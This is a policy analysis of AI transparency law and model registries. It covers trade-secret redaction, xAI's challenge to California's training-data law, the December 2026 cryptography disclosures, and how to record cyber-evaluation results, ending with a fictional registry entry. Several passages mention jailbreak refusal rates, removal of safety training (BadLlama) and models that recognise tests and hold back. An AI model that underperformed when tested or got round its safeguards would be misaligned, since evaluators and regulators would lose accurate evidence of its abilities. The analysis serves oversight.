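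The trade-secret ground for redaction covers only the developer's own secrets, but its safety report might also contain those of a data supplier or outside tester that it has promised confidentiality. Martinez (2025) notes that the developer could argue that other laws oblige it to redact these secrets, but it cannot be sure how much those laws justify removing. It may break its contract by redacting too little or face a penalty for redacting too much. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) found companies unsure how to protect their trade secrets a few weeks before the California law took effect.

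Hattingh proposes barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact for security. They would also submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already allow challenges of this kind.

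Unlike the present clause, the proposal separates commercial secrecy from security. It would need an attorney general's office with enough technical staff to judge the claims. Companies would still have an easier way to withhold information, because state law calls for "summaries" of risk assessments and a company that writes a vague summary has no redactions to justify. If the state began to contest redactions, some companies would probably redact less and write more vaguely.

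### The EU's summary of training data

The EU tries to avoid this problem for training data by specifying in advance how much detail it wants. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, so that copyright holders can defend their rights and providers can keep their trade secrets. In July 2025 the European Commission issued the template that providers must follow.

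The template asks for the amount of text only in wide bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 11 trillion and 40 trillion tokens both fall in the top band. Providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content they took. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. For data licensed from copyright holders, providers need only disclose that licences exist and what kinds of data they cover.

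The list therefore probably includes a large newspaper's website but not an illustrator's small site. A rival learns roughly where the data came from but not how the provider filtered or mixed it. This compromise is decent for researchers and large publishers but poor for individual artists. Its main advantage over a general duty to "summarise" is that every provider answers the same questions, so readers can compare the answers.

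### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, gives developers more discretion. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI released since January 2022 and offered to Californians, regardless of training compute. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 subjects, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The subjects include the sources or owners of the data, its scale, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer used it. Unlike the state's frontier AI law, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

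Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law takes its property, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries by January 2026.

The property argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Whether the government would have to pay for publishing Monsanto's pesticide data depended largely on whether the company had reason to expect secrecy when it submitted the data. The government would have to pay for publishing data submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not data submitted after the promise had ended.

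xAI contends that its choice of datasets and its ways of using them are valuable secrets and that it had no reason to expect a disclosure law. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would expose them. A company could disclose that it filters its data, for instance, without describing the filter. Hattingh also thinks it was unreasonable to assume that a new industry would stay unregulated. The point in xAI's favour is that the benefit to the public is less obvious than with, say, a list of food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might achieve some of it.

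In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own secrets too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win. On 18 November xAI asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to reverse the refusal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains in force.

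The free-speech argument matters more for frontier AI rules. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts for a reasonable purpose. xAI wants the appeals court to apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws survive. The district court chose an intermediate standard, and California wants the most lenient one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that even the intermediate standard would give companies a stronger basis for suing.

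Allowing redactions protects the frontier laws fairly well against a claim that they take trade secrets. It does much less against a claim of compelled speech, because a company can object to writing a risk report even if the report contains no secrets. The states' better answer to that claim is that the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning about datasets. Opponents of the suit told Transformer that xAI will probably lose. But a ruling against public disclosure would push governments towards confidential filings, which are also compelled but which only the government would read.

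### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

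The public learned that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist attack by quantum computers. The companies urged everyone to move to those standards and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans. They did not name the affected algorithms.

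The answers to the four questions mostly support this decision. Millions of organisations could act on a warning, and they can adopt the new standards without knowing how the attack works. A published method could let criminals or foreign governments read private messages and forge digital signatures. A summary provides most of the benefit of publishing the method. The danger will shrink as organisations switch, but it won't disappear, because anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still try to read them.

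Anthropic had been more open about its earlier findings. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, which allowed independent cryptographers to examine it and conclude that it was not practical. A sound rule is to publish an attack unless it breaks a system in use.

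The warning was handled less well. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies said in a joint notice the same day that they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares soared. The coordinated statements issued on 5 December would have been more useful on 2 December.

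Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders who cannot replace everything at once to decide which algorithm to replace first. Outsiders cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat, whereas they could check the November paper. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that this knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies could partly answer this objection by letting a few independent cryptographers review the findings and by naming a date or a stage of the transition after which they will publish, but their statement promised neither.

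State transparency laws would probably not have required the companies to report the discovery as an incident, because it was a mathematical discovery that had not yet hurt anyone. The definition of a critical safety incident covers actual harm, certain thefts and losses of control, and some kinds of deception by a model.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement. She argues that researchers who find a threat to systems in use should coordinate with the authorities and allow time for repairs. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research that produces it. People trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside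 one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

AI makes her distinction harder to maintain. If a person finds an attack, withholding the paper keeps it secret, but if a model finds one, another user of the same model might get it to find the attack again. Deciding what to publish about such an attack is therefore partly deciding who may use the model. For the same reason, Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

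### Whether openness speeds up a race

A broader objection to publishing capabilities is that it encourages rivals to hurry. An announcement shows that something is possible and worth paying for, and a company or government that learns it is behind may neglect safety to catch up. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives this objection some theoretical support. It models teams that can trade safety for speed in a race to build the first powerful AI, and the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything and that teams cannot make agreements and check that the others are keeping them. One of the main purposes of disclosure is to make such checks possible.

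Secrecy can drive a race too, because people who cannot see a rival's position may assume the worst. In the late 1950s American politicians demanded more long-range missiles because they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but America was in fact ahead. Something milder happened before the December statements, when rumours spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption. An early and accurate account of what the models had found might have quelled some of these rumours.

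Neither argument has much direct evidence from AI. The effect of a disclosure rule also depends on what rivals would have learned without it. Companies advertise the abilities of models they sell, and OpenAI publicised Astra's hacking rating while preparing to sell shares to the public. Requiring a test summary for a released model is unlikely to intensify the race much, since rivals can buy access and run their own tests. The objection is stronger for unreleased capabilities, because rivals may first learn of them from a public notice. It justifies some delay and vagueness about those capabilities, but it does not justify hiding a developer's safety measures, which rivals could copy to everyone's benefit.

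Telling only the government reduces the pressure between companies but may increase it between countries. Caputo and colleagues report that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded to the cryptography findings by calling cooperation between the companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". A foreign government could conclude from the week's statements that Washington knows of a weakness in the world's encryption, and feel pressure to find the details for itself.

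## What a registry entry should say about a model

A government that registers models has to give developers a standard form so that officials can compare entries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design for one. Hadfield co-wrote the paper and Cuéllar and O'Reilly worked with the team, so the design is in effect a fuller version of the registry the three had proposed the year before. Most of its fields are still worth having, but few cover the tools a model can use or the conditions of a test, which now matter more than the model's size.

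### The fields proposed in 2024

Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public and report eleven kinds of information.

| Field | What the developer reports | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, address and emergency contact; a unique name and status for each version | To find the responsible company quickly |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or code | To identify models that nobody can recall after release |
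| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | A rough guide to capability |
| Compute | All training operations, including post-training, to within 10% | A guide to capability that legal thresholds already use |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types such as text, video or genetic sequences | To spot models trained on material with dangerous uses |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major departures from standard designs | To help experts interpret the size and compute |
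| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters; any cloud provider | A guide to capability that does not reveal where the machines are |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | To judge the risk of theft and help governments set standards |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests the developer has run | Direct evidence of abilities and risks |
| Functions | A few plain sentences on the main purpose and other major uses | To let legislators aim rules at riskier uses |
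| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release and what triggers a response | To judge whether the developer would notice misuse |

McKernon and colleagues left out the sources and copyright status of training data because they expected developers to resist, and the location of data centres because a leaked list would help saboteurs. Almost everything in the registry would be confidential. The public could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model, which is much less than California and New York already make developers publish.

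### The case for a minimal registry

The design's main principle is that a registry should collect only information with a clear use. Extra questions take up developers' time, give officials more to read and add to what a hacker could steal. Developers would therefore report the results of tests they had already run, but would not have to run any particular test.

McKernon and colleagues would also keep registration separate from licensing. A licensed developer needs permission before it can sell a product, whereas a registered one only has to report. Licensing suits mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work. In 2024 the tests and security standards for AI were still immature, so a licensing body would have slowed releases to enforce rules whose effects nobody understood well. A registry could help governments learn enough to write better rules, possibly including a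 licensing scheme.

With only a registry, officials might learn that a model is dangerous and have no power to stop its release. The case for starting with a registry also assumes that tests are immature, which has become less true, at least for hacking, where evaluators can now show fairly convincingly that a model is dangerous. But a licensing body needs evidence that a model is safe, and a test that finds no danger is still only weak evidence of safety, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Starting with a registry is therefore still reasonable, as long as legislators do not treat it as a reason to put off stronger powers indefinitely.

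### When twice a year is too slow

Under the 2024 design, developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department had just proposed, would put constant pressure on companies for little benefit, while annual ones would leave entries out of date.

Several versions of a model could share an entry as a "family". A developer would make a full new submission only if a version exceeded the best existing member by some margin, for example 20%, in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise it would report only the new version's name. To stop developers from putting every model into one family, any requirement that one member triggered would apply to the whole family. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would need a new family.

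The 20% rule works badly for post-training. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning added 21% to the model's pretraining compute. If the developer had used 1.9 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning instead of 2 × 10^25, the increase would have been just under 20%. The developer might then have had to report only a name, even if the extra training had taught the model to operate hacking tools. The capability test is meant to catch such a case, but it works only if someone has tested the new version.

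AI progress has also sped up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measured cybersecurity tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. AISI estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Developers should therefore have to update an entry whenever something important changes, with a twice-yearly confirmation as a backstop.

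### Which fields still serve, and which are missing

The developer, version, compute and security fields are still useful. The openness field is at least as important as it was, because anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2.

A model's parameter count and number of training tokens let officials check its reported compute with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, though they are poor indicators of danger by themselves. If the parameter count were 10% too high and the token count 5% too high, the estimate would be about 16% too high. A much larger gap between the estimate and the reported compute would need an explanation.

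Other fields need changing. Officials can do little with the number of layers in a network, and would learn more from knowing whether the model reasons in text that people can read. The functions field is too easy to satisfy. McKernon and colleagues suggest that a description such as "This model generates strings of text based on prompts" would still be of value, but that description fits nearly every language model. A list of the uses the developer supports and forbids would be more informative.

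The largest gap is information about the system the model runs in. A model that can only describe a cyberattack in a text box may be able to carry one out if it has a command line and an internet connection. An entry should therefore list the kinds of tools the developer provides and any actions that need a person's approval. It should also record how many copies can work together, since many copies can divide up a task that would take one copy weeks. The capacity of the developer's computing clusters is also useful because it limits how many copies the company can run at once.

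The 2024 design omits internal use because it requires registration only before public release. McKernon and colleagues accepted that a model could do harm earlier, through theft or a loss of control during testing, but thought that supervising development would demand much more of governments. Developers can make important discoveries about a model before its release. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework, which is above the "High" level it had assigned to earlier models.

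A registry entry also needs a separate field for safeguards. The 2024 design touches on them through monitoring and red-team results, but has no place to record what the model refuses to do or which customers face tighter limits. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. A developer can change such settings without retraining the model, so the safeguards field needs its own date.

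Finally, an entry should name any model whose outputs the developer used for training, because a compute figure does not reveal distillation.

### Why one score cannot describe a capability

In April 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, each of which tests a skill in isolation. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts (30%) and completed an average of 22 steps (69%). Its "hacking score" could therefore be any of these three percentages, depending on the test and the measure used.

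Completing a whole attack is much harder than completing its parts. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 96% of the time and any failure ends the attempt. It would finish a 32-step attack only about 27% of the time (0.96^32 ≈ 0.27). Someone who saw only the success rate for each step would expect far too much of the model. Seeing only the 27% could also mislead them, because they might not realise that a small improvement at each step would let the model finish much more often.

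GPT-6 Astra's results vary even more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, gives its success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, as 63% for easy tasks, 30% for medium, 39% for hard and 0% for elite. The model did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels don't reliably predict what it can do. It averaged 59% on a second set of challenges, which requires a complete attack.

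On a third set, made up of shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 "at least once". Readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret that result. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure may be the relevant one for an attacker who can retry cheaply and without being noticed, while the one-in-ten rate is more useful to a defender who needs dependable help.

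Computing budgets and safeguards can also change a score. AISI estimated how fast cyber ability doubles assuming a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and a model might do better with more. In government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models used for comparison, according to TechInformed. The tests therefore compared underlying ability and did not show how much help a member of the public could get from each model. Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24% overall, but it never ran code of its own choosing in 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

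Each result in a registry should list the exact model version, the test, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the evaluator, the date and the uncertainty, all of which fit in a few lines.

### The UK's simulated company network

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, shows why the details matter. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a planted weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many best practices in cyber defence.

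AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results. Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A registry could record the newer model's result like this:

| Detail | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Version | A pre-release version |
| Test | Find and exploit a route through one hardened company network, without human help |
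| Tools | Known hacking tools, and others that the model built or repaired |
| Computing used | Median of $168 and 15.4 hours per successful run |
| Attempts | 12 successes in 12 runs |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Other conditions | No active defenders; a setup error gave the model extra access at the start |
| Evaluator and dates | AISI, 10–13 November 2026 |
| Uncertainty | A success rate of about 74% to 100% on this network |

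The result is strong evidence that the model can plan and complete its own route through a well-designed network for less than $200. It also shows rapid progress. Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, in April, and it succeeded in only some of its attempts.

The test result is much weaker evidence about an attack on a real company with a competent security team. A typical run took more than 15 hours, during which an alert defender might have noticed the model and shut it out. The setup error also gave the model access that a real intruder might have had to gain first. AISI would need to repeat the test with the error fixed and defenders present to find out how much each affected the result.

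AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. The results better indicate what a model could do for someone who had stolen the weights or got past the safeguards, or for the developer's staff if they used it without safeguards. Officials need to see the refusal rate alongside the cyber-range result, or they might overestimate the danger from ordinary customers. If they saw only the refusal rate, they might underestimate the damage a theft could do.

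AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy mostly supports the second criterion. Irregular's tests on real systems bear more directly on the first, where GPT-6 Astra's failure on every elite task leaves more room for doubt. A registry entry that said only "Critical" would omit this difference.

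Headline figures can mislead. Constantin's headline time for GPT-6.2 Astra is five hours, from a run that cost about $50, but the typical run took three times as long. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes out of 11 count only the runs that finished. An entry should give the number of runs started and explain why any stopped early, so that nobody can raise a success rate by leaving out unfinished runs.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Organisations can do this with a short public summary of the result, without the full technical record, but regulators may want the record of each run.

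### How much luck can change a result

A pass rate is an estimate, because a different selection of tasks would have given a somewhat different number. For a pass rate p on n tasks, a rough 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 12 of 20 tasks, p is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.6 ± 0.21, or a range of 39% to 81%. If it passes 120 of 200, the rate is still 60% but the range narrows to 53% to 67%. The range is about a third as wide with ten times as many tasks because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of n. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks of the same kind, about 95% of the ranges would contain the model's true pass rate.

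Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions once a model passes half of such tasks. If the model passes 12 of 20, its true pass rate could easily be above or below 50%, but if it passes 120 of 200, the true rate is very probably above 50%. Having too few tasks also makes the 20% rule for new submissions unreliable. A second version that passed 15 of the 20 tasks would have improved by a quarter, which would trigger a full submission, but the three extra passes could easily be luck.

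*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved copy) of Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times on The Last Ones, compared with 3 for the earlier one. Two equally good versions could differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, so it may well have been better. Both versions had the same name, so a registry that recorded only the name could not have kept their results apart.

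The rough formula doesn't work when a model succeeds every time, since 12 successes in 12 would give a range of 100% to 100%. An exact calculation finds the lowest success rate that could still plausibly produce 12 successes in a row. A model that succeeded 73.5% of the time would get 12 in a row about once in 40 tries (0.735^12 ≈ 0.025). The 74% in the Zero Energy record is this rate, rounded.

That range applies only to Zero Energy. All 12 runs were on that one network, so they show how reliably the model can break into it, but not what share of hardened networks it could break into. AISI would need to test many networks to estimate that share. For the same reason, one attempt at each of 200 tasks provides more evidence about a general ability than ten attempts at each of 20. None of these ranges accounts for a badly chosen test, a setup error or a model that holds back because it recognises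 the test, so an entry should describe such problems in words.

### A specimen entry

The entry below describes Larkspur 2, a fictional model from a fictional company, Fenmoor AI, as of its release on 12 October 2027. It uses the compute figures from the earlier example. None of the four laws requires an entry like this, although the EU's documentation form covers some of the same facts.

Fenmoor would confirm the whole entry every six months and correct a field within two weeks of the event in the last column, or sooner if it found a serious new danger. Old test results would stay on file with their version and date, so nobody mistakes them for results from newer weights. "Not collected" means the information stays with the company unless an investigator has a specific reason to ask for it.

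| Field | Entry | Access | Event that requires an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fenmoor AI, Inc.; no parent company | Public | Change of name, address or owner |
| Emergency contact | Head of safety, with a 24-hour telephone number | Regulators only | Change of contact |
| Version | Larkspur 2.0.3; no training on another model's outputs | Public | Release or internal use of a version with different weights |
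| Availability | On sale through Fenmoor's own service; weights not released | Public | Withdrawal, or release of the weights |
| Compute range | 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations | Public | Total leaves the range |
| Exact compute | 1.16 × 10^26 operations: 9.6 × 10^25 in pretraining, 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | Regulators only | Total rises by 5% |
| Size and amount of data | 400 billion active parameters; 40 trillion tokens | Regulators only | Further pretraining, or a change in size |
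| Main data sources | Public web pages, licensed books and open-source code, up to December 2026 | Public | New major source or type of data |
| Dataset list | 214 datasets, listed in an attached file | Regulators only | New dataset used in training |
| General architecture | Language model that uses some of its parameters on each token and reasons in readable text | Public | Change of general type, or reasoning that people can no longer read |
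| Full design and training code | None | Not collected | None |
| Computing capacity | Enough to run 30,000 copies at once | Regulators only | Capacity doubles |
| Data-centre locations | None | Not collected | None |
| Uses | Programming and office work; terms forbid cyberattacks and weapons work | Public | New supported use, or removal of a ban |
| Tools | Web browser, command line and file storage; purchases need a person's approval | Public | New kind of tool, or removal of an approval step |
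| Agent teams | Customers may run up to 20 copies together | Public | Limit doubles |
| Internal use | Since 22 March 2027; writes code and runs experiments in teams of up to 2,000 copies; staff approve every training run | Regulators only | New high-risk use, larger teams or less human approval |
| Cyber summary | Above Fenmoor's threshold for extra safeguards; tested by an outside firm | Public | Result crosses a threshold |
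| Cyber test record | Version 2.0.3; 200 simulated network tasks; command line and standard hacking tools; limit of 5 million tokens per task; one attempt each; safeguards off; no active defenders; outside firm, 6–17 September 2027; 120 passes, or 60% (53% to 67%) | Regulators only | New test, or discovery of an error in this one |
| Biology summary | Below Fenmoor's threshold; written planning tasks only, with no laboratory trial | Public | New test, or evidence that the model gives dangerous help |
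| Working attacks and hazardous recipes | None | Not collected | None |
| Safeguards | Refuses to help with attacks; verified security researchers have wider access | Public | Any weakening, or wider access for a group of users |
| Known ways past the safeguards | Two, with repairs due by 1 November 2027 | Regulators only | New method found, or a repair completed |
| Security summary | Staff need two approvals to copy the weights; outside firm tested the controls in August 2027 | Public | Change to the controls, or a new outside test |
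| Security weaknesses | One serious fault in access logging, under repair | Regulators only | New serious weakness, or a repair completed |
| Monitoring | Software flags signs of cyberattacks; staff review serious cases within four hours | Regulators only | Change in what Fenmoor monitors or how fast it responds |

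## Submitting technical details to a regulator in confidence

The "Regulators only" fields in the Larkspur 2 entry would need a secure route from the company to an official. In the EU, a developer records the technical details and keeps them until the AI Office requests them, while California and New York require regular summaries about internal use. To see how both systems apply to one developer, suppose the fictional Fenmoor AI had $600 million in revenue in 2026, sells Larkspur 2 in Europe and both states, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

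### The EU's documentation form

Fenmoor must finish its technical documentation by 12 October 2027, the day Larkspur 2 goes on sale in the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* that signatories may use for this. Each item on the form has boxes to show whether it is for the AI Office, national regulators or "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model.

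| Subject | What the AI Office can request | What companies building on the model receive |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | General type; main design choices and the reasons for them; total parameters, to two significant figures | General type; a range for total parameters |
| Training | Main stages and methods; reasons for the key decisions | Nothing |
| Data | Types and sources; how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data; amount, to two significant figures; checks for illegal content and bias | Types; broad categories of source; a general account of how the developer processed the data |
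| Compute | Training operations, to two significant figures; training time in days and chip-days; method of calculation; operations needed to run a standard task | Nothing |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours used in training, to two significant figures, and how the developer measured them | Nothing |
| Use | Intended or forbidden uses; kinds of product the model suits | The same, plus the hardware, software and instructions needed to build on the model |

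National regulators get rougher figures than the AI Office. Fenmoor would record 1.2 × 10^26 training operations for the AI Office but 10^26 for a national regulator. A developer may enter "N/A" for energy if its cloud or chip supplier has not provided the information needed for an estimate.

The form recommends short written answers, with 20 words on the architecture, 100 on the main design choices and 400 on the whole training process. Fenmoor can say in 400 words that it used reinforcement learning to improve the model's programming ability, but it can't explain how it did so.

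The form also includes total parameters but omits the number active on each token, which officials would need to check the compute figure. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule uses only active parameters. If Larkspur 2 had 2 trillion parameters in total and 400 billion active ones, an official who used the total would get 4.8 × 10^26 operations for pretraining, five times the true figure. The AI Office would have to ask for the active count separately.

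A bigger limitation is that the form has no field for tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers how Fenmoor made the model and what the model is for. Test results go in the Safety and Security Model Report, a separate document that only providers of models with systemic risk have to write.

### How the AI Office obtains the form

Fenmoor keeps the completed form itself. It must update the form when the facts change and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also publish contact details so that the AI Office and customers know where to send requests.

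The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Under the Code, the AI Office may ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work at that time. If it doubted Fenmoor's compute total, for example, it could ask for the figure and the method of calculation, but it would struggle to justify asking how Fenmoor checks its data for bias. National regulators must request information through the AI Office, as one might when investigating another company's recruitment software that runs on Larkspur 2.

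The Commission can also request information not on the form if it needs it to assess compliance. If a provider ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Because the company keeps the form, a hacker who breaks into the AI Office will not find the technical details of every model in Europe. But officials also see only what they think to ask for. A registry that collected the same fields from every company would let them notice an unusual model, whereas the EU's procedure works best when they already suspect something.

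The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and used it within weeks. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The requests covered security and copyright practices, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

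Regulators probably get much of their information less formally. The European Commission says its "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss risk management with a provider. Conversation is quicker than a legal demand, and a company may speak more freely. But a formal request includes a warning about fines for misleading answers and leaves a clear record of what officials asked.

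Fenmoor's customers receive their part of the form without having to ask. They can also request more information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the AI Act, and Fenmoor should normally answer within 14 days. For example, a company building medical software on Larkspur 2 could ask how reliably the model handles long patient records. Fenmoor could still withhold trade secrets.

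### The Safety and Security Model Report

Fenmoor must submit the Model Report without being asked. The report describes the model and its behaviour, the risks Fenmoor identified, how Fenmoor analysed and reduced them, any outside evaluations, and any material changes in the risks, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Fenmoor must also justify its decision to release the model and provide random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests. The samples let officials read what the model did and rely less on Fenmoor's interpretation of the score.

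Fenmoor would send documents to the AI Office in this order:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold.
2. It finalises its Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart to the states' frontier AI framework, within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.
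3. It delivers the Model Report by the day of release.
4. It updates the report when the risks change materially, and at least every six months while Larkspur 2 is among its most capable models on the market.

The Code gives a company up to 15 more business days to submit the Model Report if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. Fenmoor could therefore release Larkspur 2 on 12 October and deliver the full report in early November. Even when a report arrives on time, officials may not be able to read it before customers start using the model.

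Fenmoor may redact the AI Office's copy of the report only where national security laws require it, not to protect trade secrets. It must publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but the summary may omit sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. A model may not need a public summary if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

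The Model Report gives a regulator more evidence about a model's dangers than any document the American states require. Its main weakness is that it comes late. By the time the report is due, Larkspur 2 will have been writing code and running experiments inside Fenmoor for more than six months, since 22 March 2027.

### Internal-use summaries in California and New York

State reporting rules apply during some of those months. Both states require a large frontier developer to send, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If Fenmoor assesses Larkspur 2 regularly and reports every three months, each state will receive at least two summaries before the October release.

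California lets a developer choose a different schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York the developer has to request one, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree. If Fenmoor considered one summary a year reasonable, New York could refuse, while California would have to argue that the schedule broke the law.

A summary may tell either regulator very little. Neither law specifies how long it should be or what it should contain. Fenmoor could write:

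> We assessed internal use of Larkspur 2 under our frontier AI framework and found the catastrophic risk to be low.

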